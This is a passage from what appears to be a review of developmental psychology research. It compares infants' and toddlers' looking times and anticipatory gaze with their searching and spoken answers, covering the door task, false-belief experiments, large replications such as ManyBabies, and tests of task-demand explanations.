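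In the third experiment, a toy rolled across a stage behind curtains, and the children only had to point to the side where it had stopped. Hood and colleagues gave each child two trials with a barrier in the middle of the stage and two without, so that they could compare the child's responses to two kinds of event, as looking tests do. On the first barrier trial, 47% of the two-year-olds pointed to the correct side, compared with 75% of the children aged two and a half. Ten of the 16 two-year-olds chose the near side more often when there was a barrier, three chose it less often, and three showed no difference. This result falls just short of statistical significance, but it is the paper's best sign that some two-year-olds took the barrier into account. The sample was also selective, because the experimenters tested 34 two-year-olds to find 16 who passed the training, finished the test and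 did not keep choosing one side.

The last experiment left out the early demonstrations, so the children had no previous landing place to return to. Twenty children aged two each searched for the falling frog four times, sometimes with the shelf in place and sometimes without it. They were right on 45% of trials and did not improve, although they saw the correct answer every time, so returning to a remembered place cannot explain all the failures. But the children had just played four rounds of a guessing game at the same two windows, and Hood and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged them to guess.

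### Four doors and a wall

In the same year, Neil Berthier and colleagues published a similar test, now known as the door task. A ball rolls down a ramp and behind a screen with four doors. A wall across the ramp stops the ball behind one of the doors, and the top of the wall is visible above the screen. The child has to open the door beside the wall. *Object and event representation in toddlers* (Keen and Shutts, 2007) reports that no two-year-old did better than chance, and only three of 16 children aged two and a half did. Three-year-olds solve the task.

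The younger children understood the game. They searched eagerly, stopped when they found the ball, and could find a toy that the experimenter had simply placed behind a door. They had also watched the ball roll down the open ramp and stop at the wall. Researchers then tried to make the task easier, with these results for two-year-olds:

| Version of the task | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The child sees the ball stop at the wall before the screen comes down | 2 of 18 children beat chance | 25% |
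| The screen is transparent between the doors | 39% correct | 25% |
| A toy car has a pompom on a tall antenna that shows above the screen | 62% correct | 50% |
| The pompom shows through a window in the correct door | nearly all correct | 50% |
| Only the wall shows through the window | at chance | 50% |

The first version matters most for a claim about knowledge, because children who had seen the ball stop did not need to work out what a wall does to a ball. Nearly all of them still failed. Shutts, Keen and Spelke (2006), who ran the experiments with the car, conclude in *Object boundaries influence toddlers' performance in a search task* that gaps in physical knowledge cannot explain the poor searching.

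Recordings of the children's eye movements partly explain their errors. Two-year-olds who followed the ball to the last door and kept looking there usually opened it, but those who glanced away tended to lose track and open another. The children looked at the wall on only 20% of trials, and on those trials they were right 25% of the time, which is chance. Flashing lights on the wall, a loud clunk when the ball hit it and even a human hand to catch the ball raised scores by no more than a few percentage points. Seeing part of the moving toy helped far more than seeing the wall.

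Price tested children between two and a half and three on the door task and found that 58% of their errors were returns to a door that had been correct before or to a favorite door. She classifies these errors as failures of inhibitory control. They could equally be what children do when they do not know where the ball is but still have to open a door. However, Price also found that children who did better on a separate test of inhibitory control did better on the door task (r = 0.51).

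Another result suggests that habits of movement matter too. Rivière and Lécuyer passed a closed hand under three cloths in turn and left a toy under the middle one, where it made a visible bump. Only 45% of 29-month-olds searched under the bump, and most of the others went to the last cloth the hand had visited. Among children who wore wrist weights, which cannot have taught them anything about bumps, 78% searched correctly. Arterberry and colleagues repeated this test, along with the door task, with 24-month-olds. They found no immediate benefit from the weights, though children who wore them did better than chance after a first attempt. The children without weights did poorly on both tasks, which confirms the original door-task result in another laboratory.

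### Looking and searching at the same event

Most of these studies compare toddlers who search with infants who look, usually at different displays. Hood, Cole-Davies and Dias (2003) made a closer comparison in *Looking and search measures of object knowledge in preschool children* by giving the same children both tests with the door apparatus. The children were two and a half or three years old. In the looking test, an object rolled behind the screen, and the experimenter opened the doors on either side of the wall to show it on the correct side or the impossible one. Then the children searched for the object themselves.

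Both age groups looked longer at impossible outcomes. Most of the three-year-olds searched successfully, but significantly fewer of the younger children did, and a child's looking did not predict her success in searching. The difference in searching between the age groups is more informative than this lack of correlation, because individual looking times are often unreliable, and if nearly every child looks longer at the impossible outcome, there is little variation in looking to correlate with search scores.

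The design also had a flaw, which Keen and Shutts point out. The object always rolled from the same direction, so the children had mostly seen it on one side of the wall. An object on the impossible side was also in an unfamiliar place, and children may have looked longer for that reason. The order of the tests could also have affected their searches. Before searching, the children had watched several objects apparently pass through a solid wall, which may have made the wall seem a poor guide to the object's location.

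Mash, Novak, Berthier and Keen dealt with both problems in *What do two-year-olds understand about hidden-object events?* (2006). Their ramp could tilt either way, so children saw the ball equally often on each side of the wall. A puppet did the searching. On ten ordinary trials, it opened the correct door and found the ball, which reminded the children that walls stop balls. On four test trials mixed in with these, the puppet opened a door and found nothing, which was to be expected if the door was wrong but not if it was correct. The experimenter then lifted the screen to reveal the ball, either beside the wall where it should have stopped or beyond the wall.

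The two-year-olds looked longer when the correct door opened and there was no ball behind it. Children of this age do no better than chance when they choose a door themselves, so this is the clearest sign that toddlers can respond correctly to an event even when they fail a search test based on it. They may have learned from the ordinary trials that the door beside the wall always has a ball behind it, without thinking about solidity. But they would still have had to use the wall to tell which door that was, which children who search for the ball do not seem to do.

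The second measure is less reassuring. When the screen lifted, the children did not look longer at a ball beyond the wall than at a ball in the right place, although a similar comparison produced the Bristol result. Keen and Shutts suggest that the children had already realized from the empty doorway that something was wrong, so the ball's position no longer surprised them. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and longer looks at the misplaced ball would also have counted as success.

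### Recognizing a wrong outcome and predicting the right one

A looking test shows the child an outcome, while a search test usually makes her work it out. Hood and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain their results. A child who sees a ball under a shelf can notice that this doesn't match what she remembers, without having predicted anything. To search correctly, she has to notice the shelf, realize that it matters and work out where the ball will stop, all before she sees the outcome. On this account, infants in looking tests may not be predicting either.

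Hood and colleagues describe an experiment by In-Kyeong Kim and Elizabeth Spelke in which two-year-olds watched an object shoot off a cliff. The children judged that it looked sillier when it fell straight down than when it followed a curve. But when asked beforehand where such an object would land, they chose the spot straight below. They made a judgement in both tests, so their difficulty was not simply that acting is harder than looking.

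Keen and Shutts think the puppet experiment also shows prediction, because the children reacted to an empty doorway before they saw where the ball was. But by then the door was open and the children could see an empty space right next to the wall, so they may have realized only then that the ball should have been there. Recording where children look before any door opens would be a better test, because a look to the correct door could not be a reaction to the outcome.

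Two-year-olds can make some predictions when nothing is hidden. Kloos and Keen asked them to stand a small doll on the open ramp where it would catch the ball. After the experimenter tilted the ramp in a new direction, the children put the doll in the right place on 49% of trials, a good score given that the ramp was 75 centimeters long. With a screen in front of the ramp and only the top of the wall showing, they were right on 32% of trials, no better than chance with four doors.

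Children also make search errors when they have nothing to predict and only have to remember where the object is. This was the case in the version of the door task where they saw the ball stop, and it is the case for infants who watch a toy go into B and then reach to A. An explanation of search errors has to cover these cases too.

The looking and search results contradict each other only if we assume that a child who knows that walls stop balls will open the right door. Results from the door task undermine that assumption, because two-year-olds open the wrong door even when they have seen exactly where the ball stopped. Their errors are therefore poor evidence that they do not understand solidity. Their longer looks are evidence that they can recognize some wrong outcomes, but do not show that they could have predicted where the ball would be.

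## False belief: eye movements and spoken answers that disagree

Studies of false belief report a gap like the one between toddlers' looks and their searches, and many of the children in them are old enough to say what they expect. To pass a false-belief task, a child must expect a person to act on a belief the child knows is wrong. Judging by their spoken answers, children can do this from about age four, but some researchers have concluded from looking times that they can do it at 15 months. Other laboratories have failed to replicate some of the best-known evidence for early understanding, so the size of the gap is also in dispute.

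### The spoken task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the task in 1983 with a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. Maxi comes back for his chocolate, and the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for it. None of the children aged three to four pointed to the blue cupboard in both versions of the story, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Children did better when the chocolate disappeared from the scene. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published a simpler version, the story of Sally and Ann, in 1985.

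In 2001, Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined 178 studies of false-belief questions. At two and a half, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. At three years and eight months they were right about half the time, and after that more often than not. Changes to the story made the question easier or harder, and children passed earlier in some countries than in others, but everywhere most children's answers changed from wrong to right as they got older.

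The youngest children are wrong 80% of the time. Guessing between the two cupboards would make them wrong only half the time, so they must be choosing the one that now holds the chocolate. They may think that Maxi knows what they know, or they may hear "Where will Maxi look?" as "Where should Maxi look?", which would lead to the same answer.

### Eyes and answers in the same child

Wendy Clements and Josef Perner (1994) checked whether children who answer wrongly also look in the wrong place. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, describe the experiment. A mouse called Sam had a home with a box in front of each of its two exits. Sam thought his cheese was still in box A, but the children knew it was now in box B. The experimenter told them Sam would soon come out for his cheese, recorded which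 exit they looked at, and then asked where he would appear. Most of the young three-year-olds looked at exit A and then said Sam would come out at exit B.

Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022) report in *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction* that children looked at the cheese's current location in a version where Sam knew about the move, so the looks were not just a habit of checking the first box. Children younger than two years and 11 months showed no sign of understanding in either their looks or their answers. In this experiment, then, correct looks appeared at an earlier age than correct answers, but not years earlier.

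Comparing two responses from the same child gives better evidence of a dissociation than comparing infants in one laboratory with four-year-olds in another. The child heard a single story, so poor memory for it or lack of interest should have affected both responses. The experiment doesn't show why the two responses differed. The look came before the question, and only the answer required the child to understand the question and choose a reply.

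### Infants who seem to expect a mistake

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) left out the question. In their violation-of-expectation test, 56 infants aged 15 months watched a woman hide a toy in a green box, next to a yellow one, and later reach into the green box as if to get it. The groups then saw different events before she reached into one of the boxes.

| What happens to the toy | Where she thinks it is | Where it is | Infants looked longer when she reached into |
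|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in the green box | green | green | yellow |
| It moves to yellow while she watches | yellow | yellow | green |
| It moves to yellow while she is away | green | yellow | yellow |
| It moves to yellow while she watches, then back to green while she is away | yellow | green | green |

In every row, infants looked longer when she reached into the box where she should not expect the toy. In the last two rows, this box contained the toy, so the infants can't simply have expected her to reach where the toy really was. But with four histories and two possible reaches, each combination had only about seven infants.

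Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra (2007) recorded anticipatory looks instead, in the experiment with two small doors described earlier. In two practice trials, a woman watched a puppet put a ball in one of two boxes. Both doors then lit up with a chime, and she reached through the door above the box with the ball. One of two tests followed. In one, the woman saw the puppet move the ball from the left box to the right, then turned away when a phone rang, and the puppet took the ball away. She should still think it is on the right. In the other, she turned away before the puppet moved the ball, so she should think it is on the left. The doors then lit up again.

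The two tests control for each other. A toddler who always looks at the ball's last location will pass when the woman saw the move and fail when she missed it, and one who always looks at its first location will do the reverse. The ball was in neither box by the end, so its real location could not have drawn their gaze.

Southgate and her colleagues analyzed only the toddlers who had looked at the correct door in the second practice trial, because a toddler who never predicts where the woman will reach cannot show a prediction based on her belief. This left 20 of the 36 toddlers tested, ten in each version, according to *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021). Seventeen of the 20 looked first at the door that matched the woman's belief.

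### Beliefs, rules and attention

Baillargeon, Southgate and others took these results to mean that infants attribute false beliefs to people. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman (2005) replied that infants might only have learned a rule about behavior, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. An infant could learn this by watching her family search for keys, without knowing that beliefs can be false. The rule predicts every row of the table above and both versions of the two-door test. Perner and Ruffman also suggested a simpler explanation that fits the looking times, which is that infants store the woman, the toy and its location together and take longer to process a new combination.

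To tell whether infants understand beliefs or follow a rule about behavior, researchers need two situations that look the same but imply different states of mind. In 2011, Senju and his colleagues gave some 18-month-olds an opaque blindfold to try on and others a trick blindfold they could see through. Both groups then watched a puppet remove a toy while a woman wore a blindfold. Only the infants who had worn the opaque one looked where she would wrongly expect the toy to be. Infants following a rule about visible behavior would respond the same way in both cases, so this is good evidence against simple versions of Perner and Ruffman's account. Perner and Ruffman could extend their rule to cover what people can see through, but each extension makes it more like an understanding of the mind. However, the test is a version of the two-door experiment, which has turned out to be unreliable.

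Cecilia Heyes (2014) doubts that infants are following the person's situation. She thinks they respond to colors, shapes and movements that differ from what they remember of earlier trials. Details of the experiments give reason to take this seriously. In the two-door test, for example, the phone rang just as the woman turned away, and a toddler distracted by it might have missed what the puppet did next. The toddler would then remember the ball where the woman last saw it, and look there without considering the woman's belief. The meta-analysis by Kunin and her co-authors is evidence against the idea that infants respond only to visual newness, but it pooled studies about objects and goals, not beliefs.

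Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that participants could also pass some implicit tasks by noticing only whether someone knows where an object is, without representing what she believes. In the false-belief rows of the table, an infant who expects an ignorant person to choose wrongly would look longer when the woman chose the right box. The two-door test is harder to explain this way. The ball is in neither box, so a toddler who knows only that the woman is ignorant has no reason to look at one door rather than the other. If the two-door result was sound, it was stronger evidence of belief attribution than the looking times were.

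### Repeating the two-door test

Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues tried twice to reproduce it. They used only the version in which the woman misses the move, because it is harder to pass with a simple rule. In their first experiment, 20 of 48 children aged two to three met the criteria for inclusion, and seven of the 20 looked first at the correct door. When the experimenters asked these children where the hand would appear, six answered correctly, seven answered incorrectly and seven did not answer. The experiment therefore did not show the split between where children looked and what they said that Clements and Perner had found.

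The researchers fixed the plan for the second experiment in advance and tested 78 toddlers aged 25 months and 115 adults. Only 17 toddlers remained after exclusions. Two-thirds of the toddlers tested had failed to look at the correct door in the second practice trial, where the woman knew where the ball was. The researchers had planned to include 50 toddlers but stopped early because they would have had to test about 230 to get them. Six of the 17 toddlers looked first at the correct door, and the toddlers spent longer looking at the wrong door than the correct one (721 milliseconds against 255). Among the 54 adults included, 36 looked first at the correct door, which is better than chance.

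In these remade videos, the light and chime lasted two seconds, up from one in the originals, so toddlers learned to expect the reach a second later. The researchers still analyzed looks in the original interval, so a toddler who waited until just before the reach would have looked too late to count.

Kampis and her co-authors, who included Southgate and Csibra, removed this problem by using the original videos, with a bell in place of the dated telephone ring. They tested 160 toddlers in Copenhagen and Budapest and excluded 70 for inattention, procedural errors or not looking at either side. Of the remaining 90, 49 (54%) looked at the correct side in the second practice trial. In the test, 22 of these 49 (45%) looked first at the side that matched the woman's belief. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 31% to 60%, well below the original 85%.

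The practice trials also raise doubts about the original experiment, in which 20 of 31 toddlers looked at the correct door in the second practice trial. If toddlers looked at random, 20 or more would choose the correct door about 7% of the time, so the filter may not have selected toddlers who were predicting anything. Kampis and colleagues suggest that those who then looked correctly in the test may have done so by chance. That would have been unlikely, since random looks would produce 17 or more correct out of 20 in only about one in 800 experiments. However, the result did not recur among more than twice as many toddlers who watched almost the same videos.

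The two-year-olds did not reliably look ahead even when they had no false belief to consider, so their failure in the test does not show whether they understand false belief. The earlier premise that a child who knows would look in time is false here. Kampis and her co-authors also describe an experiment by Lu Wang and Alan Leslie in which the object stayed in the second box instead of leaving the scene. Neither young children nor adults looked where the person falsely believed it to be. Adults can predict that the person will go to the wrong box, so their eyes must not have followed their prediction.

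Louisa Kulke and her colleagues found similar problems in adults as well as children. In 2018, Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy reviewed 65 published and unpublished attempts to replicate implicit false-belief tests, 36 of them using anticipatory looking. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues report in *Action Anticipation Based on an Agent's Epistemic State in Toddlers and Adults* that failures and partial successes together outnumbered full successes for every method. The review counted outcomes and did not combine effect sizes, so a small study with little chance of detecting an effect counted as much as a large one. Even so, studies that few people would have published a decade earlier had changed the evidence considerably.

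### A test that children could follow

In 2017, Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann and her colleagues designed a test in which children do look in anticipation, with 12 false-belief trials per child instead of one. Three- and four-year-olds looked in the direction that matched the agent's belief 54% of the time, a small effect but above chance.

Kaltefleiter and colleagues repeated it with 185 children, whom they tried to test at 27, 36 and 52 months. In each video, a mouse runs through a Y-shaped tunnel into one of two boxes, and another animal goes in after it. In the practice trials, the animal knows where the mouse is. In the false-belief trials, the mouse moves to the other box and then leaves the scene. The animal sees the move in only half of these trials and never sees the mouse leave. The table gives the children's average scores, which combine where they looked first and where they looked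 longer, with chance at 50%.

| Age | Children | Practice trials | Animal saw the move | Animal missed the move | False-belief trials combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 months | 173 | 71% | 60% | 42% | 51% |
| 36 months | 142 | 69% | 57% | 43% | 50% |
| 52 months | 71 | 70% | 55% | 45% | 50% |

Children clearly looked ahead in the practice trials, so unlike in the two-door test, their failure is not just a failure to predict. The false-belief scores also fit a simple explanation, which is that what the animal had seen made almost no difference to where the children looked. The correct side was the mouse's last box when the animal saw the move and the first box when the animal missed it. The 27-month-olds therefore favored the last box by 60% when the animal saw the move and by 58% when it did not. Both figures were 57% at 36 months and 55% at 52 months.

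Young children make the same error when they answer aloud, because they go by where the object is and ignore the belief. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that children show an understanding in their eye movements that they don't show in speech. The trials in which the animal missed the move were probably harder to follow, because more happened while it was away. But children who had merely lost track would look at random, and these children preferred the wrong side at every age.

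The same study also found the reverse, with children doing better on spoken questions than on the eye-movement measure. At 52 months, 57 of the children answered an average of 1.35 out of two standard spoken false-belief questions correctly, although children of that age performed at chance on the eye-movement measure. Anyone relying on eye movements alone would have concluded that four-year-olds do not understand false belief. At 36 months, 68% of children had already passed a simplified spoken version.

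Following the videos takes a lot of attention, and the researchers left out the true-belief trials that Grosse Wiesmann's group had included to keep children looking ahead. Those trials might have helped. But the original study tested only 26 three-year-olds and 31 four-year-olds, and its overall pattern was similar, so the small effect it found was more likely due to chance.

### Implicit measures that disagree with each other

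Nearly all of these failures concern anticipatory looking. They may not count equally against the looking-time results, because there is reason to doubt that the two methods measure the same thing. Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, compared the methods directly in a study of goals rather than beliefs. They showed 24 nine-month-olds an animated fish that swam behind a round screen and came out beside a duck or a turtle. Each infant saw the fish go to the same animal every time. After eight trials, the duck and turtle swapped places. The fish then took either a new path to its old goal or its old path to a new goal.

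Infants looked longer when the fish went to a new goal, for an average of 9.6 seconds against 7.3, and 19 of the 24 did so. After the event, then, they seemed surprised that the fish had changed its goal. While the fish was still behind the screen in the first test trial, 15 infants looked ahead to where it might come out, six towards its old goal and nine towards the old location. The two measures would therefore lead a researcher to different conclusions about what the same infants expected.

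Daum and his co-authors compare the 19 of 24 infants who passed the looking-time test with the six of 24 who passed the prediction test, which exaggerates the difference. An infant looking at random would have an even chance of passing the looking-time test but a lower chance of passing the prediction test, because making no prediction counted as a failure. It is fairer to count only the 15 infants who made a prediction, though six of 15 is still no better than chance. All six also looked longer at the new goal, but this is weak evidence that prediction is the harder test of a shared ability. Since 19 of the 24 infants showed that preference, all six would show it by chance about one time in five.

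A second experiment compared predictive gaze across age groups of 24 people each. The share of test trials with a look towards the old goal rose from 25% at nine months to 42% at two years, 58% at three years and 59% in adults. Over the same ages, looks towards the old location fell from 48% to 40%, 27% and 15%. Two-year-olds were therefore about equally likely to make either prediction, although looking times suggest that infants under one expect a consistent goal. Researchers have also relied on anticipatory looks to test whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs, which requires the toddlers to predict from the goal and to allow for a mistake.

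Daum and colleagues speculate that different visual pathways in the brain produce the two responses. A simpler explanation, as with toddlers' searches, is that infants can already see the fish's choice when the researcher measures looking time, but have only a second or two to work it out when they predict it.

Sebastian Dörrenberg, Hannes Rakoczy and Ulf Liszkowski (2018) tested whether four implicit measures of false-belief understanding agree (convergent validity). They recorded two-year-olds' anticipatory looks, looking times, pupil size and spontaneous attempts to communicate. If all four tasks measured one ability well, children who did well on one should tend to do well on the others. But the children's scores on the different tasks were not correlated, and their anticipatory looks matched the agent's belief only in the version that a child could pass by looking at the object's last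 location. The lack of correlation does not show which tasks are at fault, or whether any are, because a child's score from one or two trials is very unreliable.

Evidence from other studies is divided. Kaltefleiter and her co-authors cite two studies in which children who did well on an implicit test at 18 months did better on spoken tasks at four or later, and another that found no such link. Roby (2018) reports that 2.5-year-olds whose parents used more words such as "think" and "understand" did better on an anticipatory-looking test, a link that random looking would not produce. A 2019 meta-analysis by Pamela Barone and colleagues found better results with violation-of-expectation tests than with anticipatory looking or interactive tasks. But the positive results came mainly from early, small studies, so the violation-of-expectation findings need the same large replications before anyone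 can treat them as stronger evidence.

Research on autism has found the opposite dissociation to the one Clements and Perner reported. Many autistic adults answer spoken false-belief questions correctly, but in 2009 Senju and his colleagues found that autistic adults did not look ahead to the matching door in the two-door test, while other adults did. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reviews later work with mixed results. One study found no difference between the groups, and in another, autistic adults behaved like other adults once they had seen how the scene ended. The original finding also depends on a test that many adults without autism fail. In the Munich replication, a quarter of the adults did not look at the correct door even in the second practice trial.

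### Knowledge and ignorance in 521 toddlers

The ManyBabies consortium chose implicit false-belief research for its second project. The collaborators included Baillargeon and Southgate, who had reported early successes, and Perner, Kulke and Rakoczy, who had questioned those results or failed to replicate them. They decided not to begin with false belief. In their registered plan, they argue that a test must first get people to look ahead at all, and then show whether their looks reflect what an agent has or hasn't seen. Only then would it make sense to test whether people's looks reflect the agent's mistaken belief.

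Toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and adults watched new animated scenes, designed to hold attention better than the old videos, in which an agent repeatedly goes after a target. Eye trackers recorded whether participants looked ahead to where the agent was going. In the test trials, the agent either saw or missed the event that determined the target's location. An agent who knows where the target is should go there, but an ignorant one might go either way. People who keep track of what the agent has seen should therefore look ahead to the target's location more when the agent knows where it is.

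Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) report that the 703 adults distinguished clearly between a knowledgeable and an ignorant agent, but the 521 toddlers did not do so as predicted. In pilot studies, both age groups had looked ahead based on the agent's goal. Zimmer describes a separate study that measured the same kind of anticipation in 125 toddlers by webcam. Her thesis listed the ManyBabies paper as under review at *Child Development*, which had accepted the study plan before data collection. In February 2026, Lancaster University's repository still listed the paper as an unrefereed preprint.

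The adult result shows that this version of anticipatory looking can detect whether people take account of what someone knows, but not that adults spontaneously track false beliefs, because the agent in the test never had one. An adult could pass by noticing that the agent missed something, without working out what the agent now thinks.

The toddler result doesn't directly test false belief either, but it makes the early claims harder to accept. Most researchers, whatever their view of infants, think that children distinguish knowledge from ignorance before they understand false belief. If the looks of 521 toddlers did not show that they could distinguish knowledge from ignorance, it is less likely that the looks of 20 toddlers showed an understanding of false belief.

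Toddlers may still understand the difference between knowing and not knowing. In 1996, Daniela O'Neill found that two-year-olds asking a parent for an out-of-reach toy pointed to it more often if the parent had not seen where it went. Zimmer also describes an experiment in which 27-month-olds looked differently depending on whether a speaker said "know" or "think". These results make it more plausible that the toddlers in the ManyBabies test had some grasp of ignorance but did not use it to guide their eyes in the short time available. The ManyBabies study does not settle whether the toddlers lacked the competence or the test limited their performance. A false-belief version would now be worth running with adults, but a failure by toddlers would be impossible to interpret until they can pass the knowledge-ignorance version.

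## Explaining the gaps by task demands or by weak representations

Many psychologists explain gaps of this kind by task demands. Take a seven-month-old who looks longer when a screen seems to pass through a hidden box, but makes no attempt to get a toy from under a cloth. The argument runs as follows:

1. She knows that the hidden toy still exists, as her looking shows.
2. To get it, she must also carry out one action for the sake of another, by lifting the cloth and then grasping the toy.
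3. She cannot yet do this.
4. So she fails the search test despite knowing that the toy is there.

Psychologists call the missing ability means-end skill. The same argument can also explain the A-not-B error, if the infant lacks inhibitory control rather than means-end skill, and failure on the spoken false-belief task, if the child cannot follow the question or hold back the wrong answer. A language model that misreads a prompt may fail for a similar reason.

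The argument makes a testable prediction. Suppose that 90% of infants know a toy is under a cloth, and that half can carry out the actions needed to retrieve it. Retrieving the hidden toy requires both, so if the two are independent, 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of infants should succeed. If the infants can see the toy but must perform the same actions to get it, they no longer need knowledge of hidden objects, and 50% should succeed, only five percentage points more than when the toy is hidden.

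If a proportion *k* of infants know about a hidden toy and a proportion *a* can act, the success rate is *ka* for a hidden toy and *a* for a visible one. Dividing the first rate by the second gives *k*, however hard the action is. Infants who know may also be better at acting, but this changes little, because with these figures the rate for hidden toys must lie between 40% and 50%. A large gap between visible and hidden toys would mean that infants lack something besides the skill to act.

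### The same action for visible and hidden toys

Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997), in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, tested this prediction in three experiments, each with 12 seven-month-olds. In the first, the infants practiced pulling a towel to bring a toy at its far end within reach. The experimenter then slid a screen between the infant and the toy. The screen was transparent on half of the trials and opaque on the rest, and half of the trials with each screen had no toy. Infants sometimes pull a towel for fun, so the relevant measure is how much more often they pulled it with a toy on the end than without one.

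Renée Baillargeon suggested that infants might think the opaque screen was a solid wall that would block the toy. They might also need to see the toy moving closer to keep pulling. So in the second experiment, infants pressed a button that dropped a ledge, and the toy slid down a ramp and under the screen in one movement. In the third, infants learned to press the button without any toy and with both screens, so that practice with visible toys could not give the transparent screen an advantage.

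| Experiment | Transparent screen, toy | Transparent screen, no toy | Opaque screen, toy | Opaque screen, no toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towel | 73% | 33% | 46% | 36% |
| Button | 54% | 40% | 40% | 43% |
| Button, equal practice | 67% | 41% | 51% | 50% |

Averaged over the three experiments, the infants made 1.8 extra retrievals out of seven when the toy was visible and 0.2 when it was hidden. The ratio is about 0.1, far below the 0.9 of the invented example. The infants were also willing to act when they could not see a toy. In the third experiment, they pressed the button on about half of the opaque trials, equally often with and without a toy. They pressed it less often when they could see that the ledge was empty.

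The groups were small, and the paper reports one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed test, the first two results fall just short of significance, while the third is still clearly significant. The researchers also left out 28 infants who did not master the action. Excluding them makes the sample less typical but helps the argument, because every remaining infant had shown that she could do what the test required.

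Another worry is that infants may reach for a visible toy without noticing the transparent screen, which would make that condition easier. In *Detecting Transparent Barriers*, Shinskey and Munakata (2001) addressed this with a task in which infants had to notice the barrier to get the toy. The infants still did better with visible toys.

### Simpler actions

Training can also cause problems, because an infant who is concentrating on a newly learned action may have little attention left for the hidden toy. Shinskey (2002), in *Infants' Object Search*, therefore used an action that six-month-olds can already do, reaching into a bowl of water or milk. They retrieved an object from the water on 83% of trials, from the milk on 85% when a centimeter of the object stuck out above the surface, and from the milk on 27% when it was completely covered. Ten-month-olds showed no reliable difference.

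Infants have to grope for a ball in milk, whereas sight guides the hand in clear water. They touched the object in milk on 54% of trials and lifted it out on only half of those, so some of the gap may reflect trouble grasping what they could not see. But they also put a hand in the milk less often (79% of trials, against 100% with water) and looked away from the bowl for 40% of the trial, compared with 5% with water. They seem to have lost interest in the object once it was out of sight.

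Spelke and von Hofsten (2001), in *Predictive Reaching for Occluded Objects by 6-Month-Old Infants*, avoided both training and groping. A toy moved diagonally down a board and into reach, fast enough that infants could catch it only if they started reaching before it arrived. For some infants, a box on the board hid the toy for 0.5 or 0.9 seconds. The box ended above the area where infants reach, so the toy reappeared before they could touch it. An infant who aimed before the box hid the toy only had to keep her hand where it was.

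Without the box, the 16 infants reached ahead of the toy on 34% of the trials in which it moved in a straight line. The rate was under 4% with the small box and about 2% with the large one. When the toy passed below the box in full view, infants reached on 50% to 66% of trials, about as often as infants with no box, so they did not see the box as an obstacle. They were also still paying attention, since they followed the toy with their heads on more trials with a box than without one.

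Although Spelke is one of the best-known advocates of early knowledge about objects, she and von Hofsten conclude that infants' search failures come from limits on how they represent objects as well as limits on what they can do. They allow that infants may be able to combine what they see with what they remember, but not fast enough to catch a moving toy.

### Reaching in the dark

Infants of five or six months reach for a toy after the lights go out but do not search under covers. Supporters of the task-demand account took this as evidence, since darkness hides a toy without putting anything in the way. But the two kinds of test had also differed in other ways, such as whether the toy made a sound and how much practice the infants had. Shinskey and Munakata (2003), in *Are infants in the dark about hidden objects?*, removed those differences. They showed infants aged six and a half months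 either a toy or no toy, then either turned off the light or left it on and used a cloth as a cover. The presence of a toy affected the infants' searching more in the dark than with the cloth.

The advantage of darkness is therefore real, but it has two possible explanations. A cloth makes the action harder because the infant has to lift it. It also gives the infant something to look at where the toy was, which may make the toy harder to keep in mind. Shinskey (2012), in *Disappearing decalage*, points out that comparisons of darkness with covers typically mix these two demands.

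One way to separate the two explanations is to put the screen in the dark as well. Shinskey cites preliminary results from Munakata and Stedron in which six-month-olds reached more often for a toy behind a screen in the dark than for one behind a screen in the light. The screen was in the way both times, and the only difference was whether infants could see it. Shinskey (2008), in *The Sound of Darkness*, proposes that darkness only weakens the infant's representation of the toy, while a visible cover competes with that representation. Sounds from a hidden toy also help infants find it in the dark, but not behind a visible cover. This is easier to explain if infants in the dark still have a representation of the toy that they can connect to the sound.

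### Easier tests that young children pass

The experiments so far count against the task-demand account, but they tested only one of the demands that could explain the gaps. Susan Hespos and Baillargeon gave infants actions they could manage, and found that success appeared in the same order in reaching as in looking. In looking tests, infants take account of an object's height at about four and a half months when the object goes behind a screen, but not until seven and a half months when it goes into a container. In the action test, published in 2006, infants saw a tall toy and then chose between a tall and a short hiding place. Six-month-olds searched behind the tall screen, but only infants of seven and a half months searched in the tall container.

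If the two measures were unrelated, they would be unlikely to show the same lag between screens and containers. The result also suggests that infants younger than eight months can use what they know about hidden objects to guide a reach. But the infants were choosing between two places, and preferring one requires less than deciding to search at all.

In their 2008 experiments on support, infants of five and a half months preferred to reach for a toy resting on a surface over one placed against the surface's side. At six and a half months, but not earlier, they also preferred a toy whose whole base was on the surface to one with 15% of its base on it. Looking tests had found the same ages for both distinctions. The toys were in full view, so the infants could use their knowledge of support to guide their reaching without having to remember a hidden object. Both accounts allow for that. The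 result counts only against the view that looking tests measure nothing that matters for action.

The best case for task demands comes from spoken false-belief questions. In 2016, Peipei Setoh, Rose Scott and Baillargeon tested children aged two and a half with a story about a girl, Emma, who finds an apple in one container, moves it to another and goes out. Her brother then takes the apple away. The experimenter asks where Emma will look for it, and the child points to a picture of one of the containers. Because the apple has gone, the child is not tempted to point to its real location and so needs less inhibition. Before the test question, the children also practised choosing a response by answering two easy "where" questions, again by pointing at pictures.

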